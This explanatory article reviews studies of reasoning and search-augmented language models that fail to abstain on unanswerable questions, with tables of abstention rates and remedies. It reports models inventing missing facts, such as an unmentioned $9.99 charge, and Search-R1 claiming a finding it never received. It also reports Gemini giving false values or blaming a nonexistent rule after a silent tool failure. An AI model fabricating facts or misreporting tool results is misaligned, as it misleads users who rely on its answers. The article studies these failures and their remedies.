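A reasoning model can reconsider a question many times within a single reply. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models mathematics problems that had no answer, mostly because something essential was missing or unclear in the wording. In one problem, the models had to evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗, but the operation was not defined. The prompt instructed the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked the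 necessary information.

| Model | Abstained | Abstained with the researchers' remedy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% |

When the models failed to abstain, some invented the missing information. One model calculated a saving by assuming a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In other cases, a model kept reconsidering the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that information was missing.

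Liu and colleagues argue that the models recognise the flaw but fail to act on it. The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases that would have run to the limit, the model abstained correctly at at least one of those points. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could also tell answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

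This shows that the models had usable information about the flaw, but "knowingly" is too strong, because a classifier can use a signal that has little effect on the model's answer. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, so the prompt itself revealed that it was. Still, the signal was good enough for the researchers to build a system that monitors it during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when a problem seems flawed. The system lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most 2.5 percentage points.

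It is less certain that longer reasoning makes abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 sets of questions and judges abstention much as PhantomBench does. Later papers cite it as evidence that training models to reason does not reliably improve abstention and may reduce it. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned. Going from low to high effort nearly tripled the computation per correct reply but lowered abstention on unanswerable questions only from 46.6% to 45.4%. That difference, about seven questions out of 594, could be chance.

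### Why an agent may search until it finds something false

A search agent has more opportunities to go wrong, because each search returns new text that it may mistake for an answer. False positives build up over repeated trials, as they do in a Bloom filter, but an agent can also abstain. Suppose that at each step it has a fixed chance *a* of accepting a false answer and a fixed chance *b* of abstaining, and otherwise searches again. With no limit on its searches, its chance of ending with a false answer is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

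| Chance of abstaining at each step | False answer, no limit | False answer within eight steps | Still searching after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 2% | 50% | 14% | 72% |
| 0% | 100% | 15% | 85% |

A limit of eight steps prevents many false answers by ending the search, but it doesn't help the agent detect that there is nothing to find. Most benchmarks reward right answers and give nothing for "I don't know". Training that does the same can push the chance of abstaining towards zero.

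In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, because an early guess can influence what it looks for next. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, noticed that Claude models often searched for an answer they had already guessed instead of using an open query. A passage that merely mentions the guess may then seem to confirm it.

### Questions that break partway

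Models fail in both ways, by inventing an answer and by continuing to search, on *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its 889 questions take two to five steps, one of which is impossible because the fact is unknown, a premise is false or some context is missing. For example, a question asking for the capital of the country that wins the 2050 World Cup would have an impossible first step and an easy second one. Ten models answered the questions with and without a search tool, which they could use up to eight times. They had no instruction to abstain, and their reasoning modes were off. The table gives percentages for five of them. A refusal counts as correct only if it identifies the flaw in the question.

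| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, search | Answered anyway, no search | Answered anyway, search | Searches ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 | 16.2 | 47.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 74.6 | 35.5 | 50.4 |

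Search lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of the ten models. It also seems to have made GLM-5.1 much less likely to invent answers, but half of that model's runs ended without any reply. The researchers did not ask for a reply afterwards, so nobody knows how many of those runs would have produced an invented answer.

Search caused the ten models to lose 20–67% of their correct refusals, while turning only 4–17% of their other replies into correct refusals. These percentages exaggerate the imbalance because there were more failures than correct refusals. With search, GPT-5.4 lost about ten correct refusals per 100 questions and gained seven.

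GPT-5.4 refused correctly 39% of the time when the impossible step came last, but only 8% when it came in the middle. A later step gives the agent something to continue with, but the agent has to supply the missing link to reach it. The models' main weakness was in deciding to stop, more than in explaining the flaw. Depending on the model, agents kept searching in 12–58% of the runs where they had found enough evidence to refuse. When they did refuse, they gave the right reason 85–98% of the time.

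### When searching helps

Search helps when there is an answer to find. In the over-searching study, nine models answered 55.5% of the answerable questions correctly without search and 68.8% with it. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from about 54% to 48%, but most of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average for the other eight fell by only 2.5 percentage points. With o4-mini, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search, and accuracy levelled off after about seven. Abstention kept falling as the researchers allowed more searches.

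One reason is that people write mainly about what they know. A search for how many eggs tigers lay will find many pages about tigers, but few stating that tigers don't lay eggs. For unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. Six models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated this, and 16–20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer, though the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. When the researchers added to the collection ten documents per question explaining why it had no answer, abstention rose by just 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search tool ranked those documents too low.

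GPT-4o-mini also abstained less after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, but its abstention did not change much after a series of unanswerable ones. Changing the prompt was a simpler remedy than adding documents. Prompts that told the models they could abstain, showed them examples of abstention or had them first judge whether the question was answerable raised abstention by 10–13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points.

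### A search tool that can return nothing

Like Hopfield's network with a threshold of zero, an ordinary search tool returns its best matches even if none of them is relevant. Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers to 557 questions from a copy of Wikipedia, then gave agents the questions. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then replaced the passages with a message saying that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table shows averages over the two sets of questions for six of the seven agents. In the remaining runs, the agent answered correctly from memory or gave no final answer.

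| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, with message | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

(The wrong-answer rates are upper limits, because the automatic marking missed some right answers.)

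The message greatly changed how the two Qwen models behaved. Search-R1, a small model whose training rewarded only exact right answers, searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of those wrong runs, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. After four messages that nothing had been found, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is correct in *Hamlet*, so here the model invented the source, not the fact. One would expect this behaviour from Search-R1's reward, but the model also differs from the other agents in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

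Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 often answered from memory, which is reasonable when they know the answer. In about 45% of the runs with the message, Opus answered correctly without any supporting passage. An instruction to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer raised its abstention rate from 1% to 21%. Most of the added abstentions replaced right answers, which fell from 41% to 26%, while wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%. Opus was still right to withhold unsupported answers, because the instruction asked for evidence.

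Other tools can also fail without reporting it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up details such as bank balances with a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no false replies in 172 trials. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45% of replies were false. That figure includes replies that implausibly gave the placeholder as the answer and replies that blamed a nonexistent rule.

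The researchers then required the model to begin each reply by stating whether retrieval had worked. Across all types of failure, false replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. But every lookup in the experiment failed, so the results can't show whether the rule would also make the model reject usable values.

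Search tools face that risk because they have to determine on their own whether a search has failed. In their main test, Chandradevan and colleagues triggered the message only for questions whose answers they had removed. When they used a strict language-model judge with Qwen3-8B instead, it triggered the message for 61–71% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 28–36% of the answerable ones. A more lenient automatic check triggered it for only 5–7% of the answerable questions, but for at most 37% of the unanswerable ones.
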